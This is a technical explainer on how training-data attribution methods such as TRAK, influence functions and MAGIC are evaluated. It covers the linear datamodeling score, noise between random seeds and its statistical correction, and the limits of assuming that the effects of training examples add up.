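# Benchmarks and metrics for judging training-data attribution methods

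## What attribution methods estimate

Training-data attribution scores each example in a machine-learning model's training set by its contribution to a particular output of the trained model. A model may learn from billions of examples, and training leaves no record of how each one affected the model, so attribution methods try to estimate these contributions. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on next and trace unwanted behaviour to its source. The scores are difficult to check because there is no list of true contributions to compare them with.

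*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set of $n$ examples and returns $n$ real numbers, one per example. For example, the training set might be CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "dog" or "truck". If an image classifier trained on it correctly labels a new photograph of a dog, the query is that photograph together with the answer "dog", and the method returns 50,000 numbers. A large positive number marks a training photograph that pushed the classifier towards "dog" on this query, a negative number marks one that pushed it away, and a number near zero marks one that made little difference. For a language model, the training examples are passages of text, and the query is usually a prompt with the model's reply.

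### The number being explained

The scores have to refer to some measurable quantity. The model output function supplies it: a rule $f(z;\theta)$ that turns a query $z$ and the model's parameters $\theta$ into a single number. The obvious choice is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a classifier that gives the correct answer probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$. Many studies use the log-odds of the correct answer instead:

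$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

One reason is that the loss flattens out once a model is confident. If $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by only about 0.009, while the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9. A second reason is that most methods predict the effect of a group of examples by adding up individual scores, which works only if the output responds roughly linearly to the presence or absence of each example. Park and colleagues argue that the log-odds are much closer to linear in this sense than the loss is. The log-odds also simplify the algebra, since the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-f})$, as in ordinary two-class logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a good attribution formula for decades.

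Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used an experiment to choose an output close to the log-odds. They trained 200 models on the same random subset of CIFAR-10 and examined how each candidate output varied between runs. Least-squares fitting works best when this variation follows a bell curve. Only the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score among the wrong ones, passed their check. The loss, the model's confidence and correctness all failed. Correctness also never varied between runs for over 30% of the test images, which left nothing to explain for those images.

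Some behaviours have no ready-made numerical measure. For these, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, samples several replies from the model, has a second language model grade how strongly each reply shows the behaviour, and builds a differentiable loss from the grades.

### The counterfactual question

"Contribution" could mean many things. Most of the field has settled on the meaning that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into modern machine learning: how would the model's prediction change if this training example had been absent? For a training example $z_m$ in a dataset $D$ and a query $z_q$, the answer is the leave-one-out effect,

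$$f(z_q;\theta(D\setminus\{z_m\}))-f(z_q;\theta(D)),$$

where $\theta(D)$ stands for the parameters that training on $D$ produces. Computing it directly for the dog photograph would take 50,000 further training runs. Attribution methods are mostly attempts to get the answer without them.

Going from single examples to groups requires the extra assumption, stated explicitly by Quirke and colleagues, that the effect of removing a set of examples roughly equals the sum of the leave-one-out effects. This can fail when the data contains duplicates. If a training set holds two copies of a decisive photograph, removing either one alone may change nothing, so the sum wrongly predicts that removing both will also change nothing. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages an example's effect over all possible subsets of the data, accounts for such overlaps. But it requires $2^n$ training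 runs for $n$ examples, too many for even tiny datasets.

### The families of methods

**Influence functions** replace removal with a very small change. One gives the training example slightly more or less weight, works out how fast the trained parameters would shift, and extrapolates in a straight line to full removal. The result is a product of three terms:

$$\tau(z_q,z_m)=\nabla_\theta f(z_q;\theta)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m;\theta)$$

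The right-hand gradient gives the direction in which the training example pulls the parameters, and the left-hand one gives the sensitivity of the query's output to the parameters. Between them stands the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. Koh and Liang read this term as the resistance of the other training examples: where the loss surface is flat, little opposes the pull, and the example's influence grows. Dividing by $n$ gives the predicted change on removal. (Papers differ over the sign, because some score the effect of adding an example and others the effect of removing it.)

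The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks violate both assumptions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore interprets the formula, when applied to a network, as describing a more local change: how the parameters would move if one gave the example extra weight while penalising drift from the current parameters and outputs. This can differ considerably from the change produced by retraining from scratch.

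**EK-FAC** approximates the Hessian, which is too large to compute in full, with a billion times a billion entries for a network with a billion parameters. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It then keeps the main directions of that approximation and re-estimates the curvature along each. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains this correction compactly. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. **TrackStar** also works from a single trained model, but uses a different curvature estimate and compresses the gradients before storing them, which suits very large text collections.

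**TRAK** approximates the network with a model that is linear in its parameters and treats each example's gradient as an input to a logistic regression. Random projection shrinks each gradient to a few thousand numbers, and a simplified version of the classical leave-one-out formula converts these into scores. TRAK usually averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, then sets the smallest scores to zero.

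**TracIn** drops the curvature term. It takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), multiplies each product by the learning rate at that checkpoint and adds up the results. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes **Grad-Dot** as the same calculation with only one checkpoint.

**SOURCE** and **MAGIC** follow the training run. Training is a long chain of small updates, and in principle one can differentiate through the whole chain to find how the final output depends on the weight of each example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes that derivative exactly, but still extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in weight to full removal. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each; *Training Data Attribution via Approximate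 Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used six checkpoints. Unlike influence functions, both methods can account for the optimiser and for when an example appeared. Both also need information from the training run, so outsiders can't apply them to the original training if a company publishes only the model's final weights.

**Datamodels** estimate the effect of training examples directly, by retraining many models, which takes a lot of compute. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers on random halves of the data, recorded the margin on each query, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were included. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. A penalty drives most of them to zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on few examples.

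The last two methods do not estimate a counterfactual, and researchers include them mainly for comparison. **RepSim** ranks training examples by how closely their internal representations, typically the activations in the network's last hidden layer, resemble the query's. **BM25**, a text-search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It does not use the model, so its ranking for a given text would be the same whichever network had produced that text. If BM25 does well on a test, another method's high score on it need not reflect how the model learned. Park and colleagues distinguish finding text that supports a model's statement from finding the text that caused the model to make it.

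### This run, or the average run

The counterfactual question is ambiguous because training a network involves chance, chiefly in the initial weights and the order of the data. This ambiguity matters for nearly every test. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, which may make different predictions about the dog.

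One version of the question keeps the seed. The experimenter repeats the original run with the same initial weights and the same data order, sets the weight of one example to zero, and compares the two models. Any difference then comes from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. The other version asks what would happen on average over many seeds. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a model trained on a subset $S$ with random choices $\xi$ as

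$$f_q(S,\xi)=F_q(S)+\varepsilon_q(S,\xi),$$

where $F_q(S)$ is the average over seeds and $\varepsilon_q$ is the noise of the individual run. The second version of the question concerns $F_q$ alone.

Suppose, for example, that removing one photograph changes the log-odds of "dog" by −0.3, +0.2, −0.4, −0.1 and +0.1 under five seeds. The average effect is −0.1. A method that predicts −0.1 is exactly right about the average but wrong about the second run, where including the photograph lowered the log-odds.

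Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction $\hat f$ accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can shrink the first term. The second term is the variation between seeds, which no method that predicts from the dataset alone can reduce. Fixing the seed removes this variation, so perfect prediction becomes possible, at least in principle.

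Whether to estimate the average effect over seeds or the effect in a single run depends on the purpose. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next training run cares about the average, because that run will have a new seed. An investigator asking why a deployed model gave a particular answer cares about the run that produced that model. Datamodels and the definition in Bae and colleagues both aim at the average, while MAGIC aims at the single run. One can recover the average effect by averaging a near-perfect single-run method's scores over seeds, but one can't recover the effects in individual runs from the average alone.

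An example can make a model's answer far more variable without changing its mean, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) takes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs as the target. The attribution scores are also noisy. TRAK uses random projections, and the scores from any method that reads gradients from a trained model depend on that model's seed. Vary and colleagues treat this noise as a separate source of error, which averaging over several models reduces.

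### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A retraining test compares the changes a method predicted with the changes the experimenter measured. Researchers usually summarise the agreement between the two as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

Pearson correlation measures how close the paired numbers lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank in its list and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order matters. If a method predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the measured values are 1, 2, 3 and 100, the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is right. The Pearson correlation is about 0.79 because the last point is far from the line through the other three. Pearson correlation is therefore more sensitive to a few extreme values.

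The linear datamodeling score, the most common summary of retraining tests on random subsets, normally uses Spearman correlation, whereas Deng and colleagues use Pearson correlation for leave-one-out tests. When the predicted and actual values jointly follow a normal distribution, Vary and colleagues convert Pearson to Spearman with $\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\tfrac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho_{\text{Pearson}}/2)$, which turns 0.50 into 0.48. Neither correlation changes if every prediction is multiplied by ten, so absolute error is also needed to judge how well a method predicts the size of a change in output.

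### Why a convincing list is weak evidence

The easiest check is to read the top-ranked examples and see whether they make sense. Early papers relied on it, and many papers still include a panel of images or passages. Park and colleagues call it "subjective and unreliable", but grant that it can serve as a sanity check. People judge the examples by resemblance, which a method can easily find without any information about training. For example, RepSim will find dogs that look alike, and BM25 will find passages with matching words.

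Resemblance can also mislead about whether a training example helped or hurt a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some training images of a 7 made it less confident about a test image of a 7. Someone judging by similarity would have counted those images as helpful. It is just as easy to dismiss an example that did shape the output because it looks irrelevant.

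Stronger tests compare the scores with something other than a reader's impression. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) divides common tests into those that measure how well the scores predict retrained models' outputs and those tied to an application. Tests in the first group retrain the model on random subsets of the data, without single examples, or without the top-ranked examples. When a language model is too large to retrain, researchers use substitutes that need less compute. Other tests plant or identify the responsible examples in advance, check minimal properties that any sound method should have, measure the benefit in tasks such as data selection, or try to manipulate the scores.

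## Predicting the outputs of models retrained on random subsets

Correct attribution scores should predict how the model would behave after training on a different subset of the same data. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests this. An experimenter retrains the model on many random subsets of the training set and checks whether the attribution scores rank the resulting outputs correctly.

The test is based on the datamodels of Ilyas, Park and colleagues, which use fitted weights to predict a retrained model's output from the random subset it was trained on. In TRAK, Park and colleagues kept this prediction problem but used attribution scores as the weights instead of fitting them. Most attribution methods already give each training example a score, so researchers can test any number of methods on the same collection of retrained models.

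### Computing the score

For a single query $z$, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, usually half the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query. To reduce the effect of chance in training, train several models per subset with different seeds and average their outputs.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The sum $g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$ is the method's prediction.
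4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the $m$ predictions and the $m$ measured outputs.

The method's LDS is the average of these correlations over many queries. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training data, trained five models per subset, and averaged over 2,000 queries. For the dog photograph, this means taking 100 random selections of 25,000 training photographs, averaging the log-odds of "dog" across the five models for each selection, and comparing the 100 averages with 100 sums of 25,000 scores. This takes 500 training runs per dataset, but the same 500 models work for all 2,000 queries, because testing another query only requires running the trained models on it.

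A case with four training examples shows the arithmetic. Let their true effects on the output be 8, 5, 4 and 2, and let these effects simply add up, so that a model trained on the first two examples has an output of 13. Method A scores the four examples 5, 6, 3 and 1. It overrates the second example and puts it ahead of the first. There are six subsets of two examples:

| Examples in the subset | Measured output | Rank | Method A's prediction | Rank |
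|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The differences between the two ranks are 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. The formula for Spearman correlation gives $1-\frac{6\times 10}{6\times 35}=0.71$. The subsets that contain only one of the first two examples lower Method A's score, because these are the subsets where its mistake matters.

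### Which examples count

The Pearson version of the LDS, which uses the sums themselves instead of their ranks, has a simple interpretation when effects are additive and training is free of noise. Suppose that the output of a model trained on $S$ is a constant plus the sum of the true effects $a_i$ of the examples in $S$, and that $S$ is a random subset containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples. Whether a given example is in $S$ is a yes-or-no variable with variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Because the size of $S$ is fixed, the presence of one example makes every other slightly less likely, and the covariance between any two of these variables is $-\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n-1)$. Putting both facts into the covariance of the two sums gives

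$$\operatorname{Cov}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i,\ \sum_{i\in S}a_i\Big)=\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tau_i-\bar\tau)(a_i-\bar a),$$

where $\bar\tau$ and $\bar a$ are the averages over the training set. The variance of each sum has the same factor in front, so the factor cancels when one divides to get the correlation:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i,\ \sum_{i\in S}a_i\Big)=\operatorname{Corr}_i(\tau_i,a_i).$$

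The left-hand side is the Pearson LDS, and the right-hand side is the ordinary correlation between scores and true effects across all training examples. For Method A, both are 0.77 regardless of subset size.

The LDS evaluates the whole list of scores, so weak examples can dominate it if there are enough of them. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs each raise the log-odds of "dog" by 0.1, while the effects of the other 49,950 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. A method that scores the 50 exactly and gives everything else zero gets a Pearson LDS of 0.53, while one that gives those 50 zero and scores the rest exactly gets 0.85. The first method gets the lower LDS even though it is better for finding which photographs taught the model to recognise this dog.

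Adding the same constant to every score leaves the LDS unchanged, because all the subsets are the same size. A method could therefore turn every negative score positive, labeling every harmful example as helpful, without changing its LDS.

### The first comparisons

Datamodels provide a natural upper reference for the test, since their weights come from fitting the very relationship that the LDS measures. With enough retrained models and a small enough penalty, the fit finds the best additive predictor there is. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts for this reason, though one whose cost is often prohibitive. Their comparison gave the following scores, with the number of trained models that each method used in brackets:

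| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | not tested | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

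TRAK beats the oracle here only because the oracle has too little data. On CIFAR-10, for example, the regression estimated 50,000 weights from 5,000 models. When fitted to more models, datamodels outperform TRAK. Park and colleagues also compared the scores themselves. Among training images to which the datamodel gave a nonzero weight, TRAK's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the datamodel's, while TracIn's had none.

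These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they somewhat overstate TRAK's advantage over rival methods. Its designers built it to do well on the LDS, and on CIFAR-10 they chose its cut-off for small scores by maximising the LDS on the models that TRAK itself used. They also compared it with weak versions of the rival methods. Influence functions used gradients from the network's last layer only, because including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory, and TracIn used heavily compressed gradients. Bae and colleagues later tested stronger versions, with EK-FAC for the influence functions and uncompressed gradients for TracIn. When they averaged each method over ten trained models, their own method, SOURCE, had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10.

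### Near-perfect scores with a fixed seed

All the scores in the table above are below 0.5. Ilyas and Engstrom reported much higher ones for MAGIC in 2025. When they dropped a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. It reached 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing on that model.

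The *Bergson* team has since reproduced the result with its own implementation and a wider choice of competitors. In June 2026 Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text from the WikiText collection. They attributed the model's loss on 50 held-out passages and compared the predictions with 400 retrained models:

| Method | LDS (Spearman) | Pearson version |
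|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

The methods rank by how closely each tracks the training run. EK-FAC ran without gradient compression here, and Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar's score consistent with the compression it applies.

The seed matters a great deal for interpreting this table. Ilyas and Engstrom fix it by design. Quirke and colleagues very likely did the same for their 400 models, though they do not say so outright. They copied the MAGIC set-up, and their software removes an example by setting the weight of its loss to zero, which leaves the order and the batches unchanged. Vary and colleagues, who followed *Bergson*'s procedure in their own GPT-2 experiment, also describe the procedure as sharing each seed across all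 subsets.

Fixing the seed raises the highest attainable score to 1, because it removes the variation between runs. It also makes the target a single run, which contains effects peculiar to that run, such as those of a passage that happened to appear just before the end. MAGIC can pick up these effects because it differentiates through that run. SOURCE estimates the effect of removing an example averaged over the points in a segment where it might have appeared, so for SOURCE they are noise. Some of the gap between 0.983 and 0.387 may therefore come from the choice of target rather than the quality of the approximation, but the table isn't enough to determine how much. It shows that MAGIC predicts this particular run almost perfectly, but not that MAGIC's scores from one run would predict the average over new seeds equally well.

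MAGIC's results also depend on how the model is trained. The method needs the model's output to respond smoothly to small changes in the weight of a training example, and with many standard training recipes it doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore adjusted the recipes, for instance by adding a small constant inside Adam, the algorithm that updates the language models' parameters, to keep the derivatives from becoming extremely large. Park and colleagues had made a comparable change for QNLI, removing a layer that flattened the network's outputs because doing so raised the LDS. Neither change is improper, but the resulting scores are for models modified for the evaluation.

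### Why scores from different set-ups don't compare

EK-FAC's 0.257 looks poor beside the 0.464 that Vary and colleagues obtained for the same method, with the same GPT-2 model and almost the same amount of Wikipedia text. The difference between the two figures, 0.21, is larger than the 0.13 that separates SOURCE from EK-FAC in the *Bergson* table. Several choices could account for it:

- Vary and colleagues averaged EK-FAC's scores over ten trained models, while *Bergson*'s EK-FAC works from a single checkpoint. In the experiments of Bae and colleagues, this kind of averaging raised the LDS of influence functions considerably.
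- They averaged the measured outputs over five seeds, which brings them closer to the average effect that the scores estimate.
- They trained much more gently, with a learning rate of 0.00003. The *Bergson* experiment used the MAGIC recipe, which peaks at 0.0008, about 27 times higher. A model that moves less during fine-tuning probably responds more linearly to its data, although neither group tested this.
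- They retrained on random halves of the data. Quirke and colleagues do not state what share they dropped, but the MAGIC experiments they followed dropped between 1% and 20%.

No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. An LDS of 0.46 in one paper is therefore no evidence that a method beats one with 0.39 in another. Even the ranking of methods can change with the training recipe. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions generally did better than TracIn on fully trained models, but worse on models trained for only three passes through partly corrupted data. Influence functions assume that training has converged, which was not true of the models trained for three passes.

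### When effects don't add up

Step 3 of the procedure adds up individual scores, so it can capture only additive effects. Park and colleagues acknowledge that if no sum of individual contributions predicts the output well, no attribution method can score well.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection, arguing that the contribution of one piece of data often depends on what else is present. Two sources may be redundant, so that either one is enough, or complementary, so that neither helps without the other. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal 1 if the training set includes the corresponding source and 0 if it doesn't. If a model answers a question correctly only when it has seen both sources, its accuracy on that question is the product $z_1z_2$, which no sum of separate contributions can reproduce.

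If each source has an even chance of being in the subset, the best additive predictor of $z_1z_2$ is $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac12z_2$, which is off by a quarter in all four cases but still explains two thirds of the variance. For a question that requires $k$ sources together, the share falls to $k/(2^k-1)$. With four sources it is 27%, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.52. Even a method with the best possible scores for that question would therefore look mediocre, and the LDS would not show that the additive assumption was the cause.

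Heidari and colleagues replace the sum with a model that can express such dependencies. In one version, the prediction for $d$ groups of training data is a sum of a few products,

$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}(p_{r1}+q_{r1}z_1)(p_{r2}+q_{r2}z_2)\cdots(p_{rd}+q_{rd}z_d),$$

which needs only $2dR$ parameters, although there are $2^d$ possible subsets. The "both sources" case takes a single product. They tested the approach on small networks that learned to chain three arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 24 groups. Some taught the same step and were redundant, while groups that taught different steps were complementary. After seeing the results for about 1,000 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, another version of the model, which links the groups in a chain, had 89% less squared error than an additive datamodel.

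That task was built to contain strong interactions, so the 89% is weak evidence about ordinary data. A second experiment, which fine-tuned a model on factual associations, is more informative. The additive datamodel explained 58% of the variance on unseen subsets, and the sum of products explained 67%. Interactions did matter, but the additive datamodel captured most of the variance that either model could explain. Both models worked with whole groups of training data, and interactions between single examples may be weaker or stronger.

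MAGIC also predicts by adding up scores, and its predictions were almost perfect when only 1% of the data was missing but got worse as the share rose towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, since a linear approximation around the full training set becomes less accurate further away. So the additive assumption looks sound for small random removals, at least under their smooth training recipes, and is more doubtful for large ones. A low LDS on half-size subsets could therefore mean that the scores are bad or that the effects don't add up. Comparing the method with a well-fitted datamodel would show which, but this is only feasible for models small enough to retrain many thousands of times.

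### Order without size

The LDS is a correlation, so it does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size, and predictions can score well despite large errors. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted losses against measured ones, the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same axes, while MAGIC's needed no rescaling. For someone who wants to know how much a model's loss would rise without a certain batch of documents, the size of the predictions may matter more than the LDS.

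Switching from Spearman to Pearson correlation makes little difference in practice. Vary and colleagues compared them in 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, and the two never differed by much more than 0.02. The gap is somewhat wider for the weaker methods in the *Bergson* table, reaching 0.044 for SOURCE. Unlike either correlation, measures based on squared error, such as those of Heidari and colleagues, penalise predictions of the wrong size.

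On the cat and dog photographs, Park and colleagues found that TRAK tended to do well on the same queries as datamodels, which suggests that some outputs are easier to predict from the data than others. A method's average LDS therefore depends partly on which queries the experimenter chose.

### How much data to leave out

Half-size subsets have a statistical advantage. In the derivation above, the variance of the true outputs across subsets is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest at one half. Dropping 1% of the data instead of 50% shrinks the typical spread of the outputs about fivefold, while the variation between seeds stays roughly the same. Experimenters who retrain with fresh seeds therefore need large removals to see any effect, while those who fix the seed can use small ones.

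In most comparisons, subset size hardly affects which method scores best. Park and colleagues scored TRAK on subsets with 50% and 75% of the data and found that the same queries did well both times. Bae and colleagues tried a range of sizes, and the ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same. The exception was the removal of a single example, where every method's LDS dropped sharply.

When the effects of training examples interact, the correct scores depend on the size of the subsets. For example, a training set might contain two copies of an influential photograph, either of which is enough to produce the full effect on the model. In a random half of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so the best additive score for each copy is half the photograph's full effect. If the experimenter drops only 1% of the data, the other copy is almost always present, and the best score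 falls to a hundredth of the full effect. A method that is right at one subset size is therefore wrong by a factor of 50 at the other. The test with random halves credits the photograph for what it taught the model, while the 1% test comes closer to measuring what would happen if someone deleted one copy from the actual model's training data.

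## Noise, bias and cost in retraining-based scores

The LDS requires $M\times R$ training runs, where $M$ is the number of random subsets and $R$ is the number of seeds per subset. With 100 subsets and five seeds, Park and colleagues needed 500 runs per dataset. Bae and colleagues also used 100 subsets, but used as many seeds as they could feasibly run: 5 for the language tasks, 10 for handwritten digits, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for small regression problems. Their totals ranged from 500 to 10,000 runs per task.

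Small models make repeated retraining practical. The timings in the TRAK paper imply that one training run on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip takes about half a minute for CIFAR-10, 9 minutes for QNLI and 17 minutes for ImageNet. On a single chip, 500 runs would take roughly four hours, three days and six days, respectively.

Even 500 runs do not measure the LDS exactly. Vary and colleagues trace the error to randomness in the retraining, randomness in the attribution scores, and too few subsets. All three tend to make a method look worse than it is.

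### How training noise lowers the score

Take one query, and let $g(S)$ be a method's prediction for subset $S$. The experimenter wants to compare $g(S)$ with $F(S)$, the output averaged over all possible seeds, but has only $\bar f_R(S)$, the average over $R$ seeds. The difference between the two is noise. It averages to zero for every subset and has no connection with the predictions, so it leaves the covariance unchanged:

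$$\operatorname{Cov}(g,\bar f_R)=\operatorname{Cov}(g,F).$$

The noise does increase the variance of the measured outputs. If $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F$ across subsets (the signal) and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance between seeds, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f_R)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. One of those is now too large by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ is the ratio of noise to signal. Hence

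$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Adding subsets does not reduce it, because $M$ does not appear in the formula.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each query on three tasks and took the median. The table applies the formula to a method whose true correlation is 0.50:

| Task | Median $\lambda$ | Reading with 1 seed | With 5 seeds | With 20 seeds | Seeds needed to lose at most 5% |
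|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.462 | 32 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.495 | 4 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.458 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 2 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of seed accounts for about 77% of the variance in a single run's output, and the choice of training images accounts for 23%. This is probably because the CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights, whereas the two language models start from the same pretrained weights every time.

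Because of attenuation, even a method that predicted the average output perfectly would reach an LDS of only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds per subset. Park and colleagues reported 0.271 for TRAK on CIFAR-10. Vary and colleagues copied their training recipe, so the formula can be applied to that figure, and correcting for the noise raises it to roughly 0.35.

For any one query, the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it should rarely change which method scores highest on a shared set of retrained models. But it does distort comparisons between studies. A method tested with 20 seeds, as in Bae and colleagues, would score about 20% higher on CIFAR-10 than the same method tested with five. Bae and colleagues used as many seeds as they could because they had noticed that scores rose with more seeds, especially for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE.

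### Subtracting the noise

Training more models per subset helps, but on a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less certain. Vary and colleagues show that with the best balance between the two, the bound on the typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

Their alternative is to measure the noise and subtract it. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, published the underlying correction in 1904. It works as follows:

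1. Train at least two models on each subset, with different seeds.
2. For each subset, compute the average output and the variance between seeds.
3. Average those variances over all subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Two seeds say little about the noise in one subset, but a hundred such pairs give a usable estimate.
4. Compute the variance of the average outputs across subsets and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. What remains estimates the signal variance $\sigma_F^2$.
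5. Compute the Pearson correlation between predictions and average outputs, using the corrected variance in place of the measured one.
6. Convert the result to a Spearman correlation with the arcsine formula for normally distributed pairs.

Suppose that, with two seeds per subset, the average outputs have a variance of 2.7 and the variance between seeds is 3.4. Averaging over two seeds halves the seed variance to 1.7, which leaves a signal variance of 1.0. If the predictions have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the outputs, the uncorrected correlation is $0.5/\sqrt{2.7}=0.30$ and the corrected one is 0.50.

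With this correction, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of eight times as many. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the uncorrected scores levelled off below the true value, as the formula predicts, while the corrected scores kept improving with more compute. Using two seeds with the correction removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds without it.

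Researchers who want to compare a new method with published results may prefer the familiar five-seed score, even though it is biased. They can train two models per subset, estimate the noise-free correlation and $\lambda$, and then reintroduce the attenuation for $R=5$. Across the three tasks, this matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs. A 500-run test would then need about 100 to 240 runs.

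### Averaging the attribution scores

Averaging the attribution scores of $E$ independently trained models divides the variance of the noise in those scores by $E$, and the same reasoning as before gives

$$\rho_E\approx\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}},$$

where $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in the attribution scores and $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation that an unlimited number of models would reach.

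Correcting for noise in the scores, as one does for training noise, would be misleading. Training noise comes from the test, whereas anyone who runs the method on one model gets the noisy scores. A higher LDS from averaging is therefore a real improvement, but it requires extra models.

On the cat and dog photographs, TRAK's LDS rose from 0.096 with one model to 0.203 with five, a factor of 2.1. This is close to the factor of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ that the formula gives when nearly all the variation in a single model's scores is noise, though the formula fits TRAK only roughly because TRAK averages two parts of its calculation separately. A table that compares a method averaged over ten models with another run on one model therefore partly reflects the difference in compute.

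Vary and colleagues use the formula to predict how far averaging will take a method. To estimate $c$, they subtract one model's predictions from another's. The shared signal cancels, and half the variance of the difference is the noise. The forecast for $E$ models, based on $K$ models, is then

$$\rho_E\approx\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

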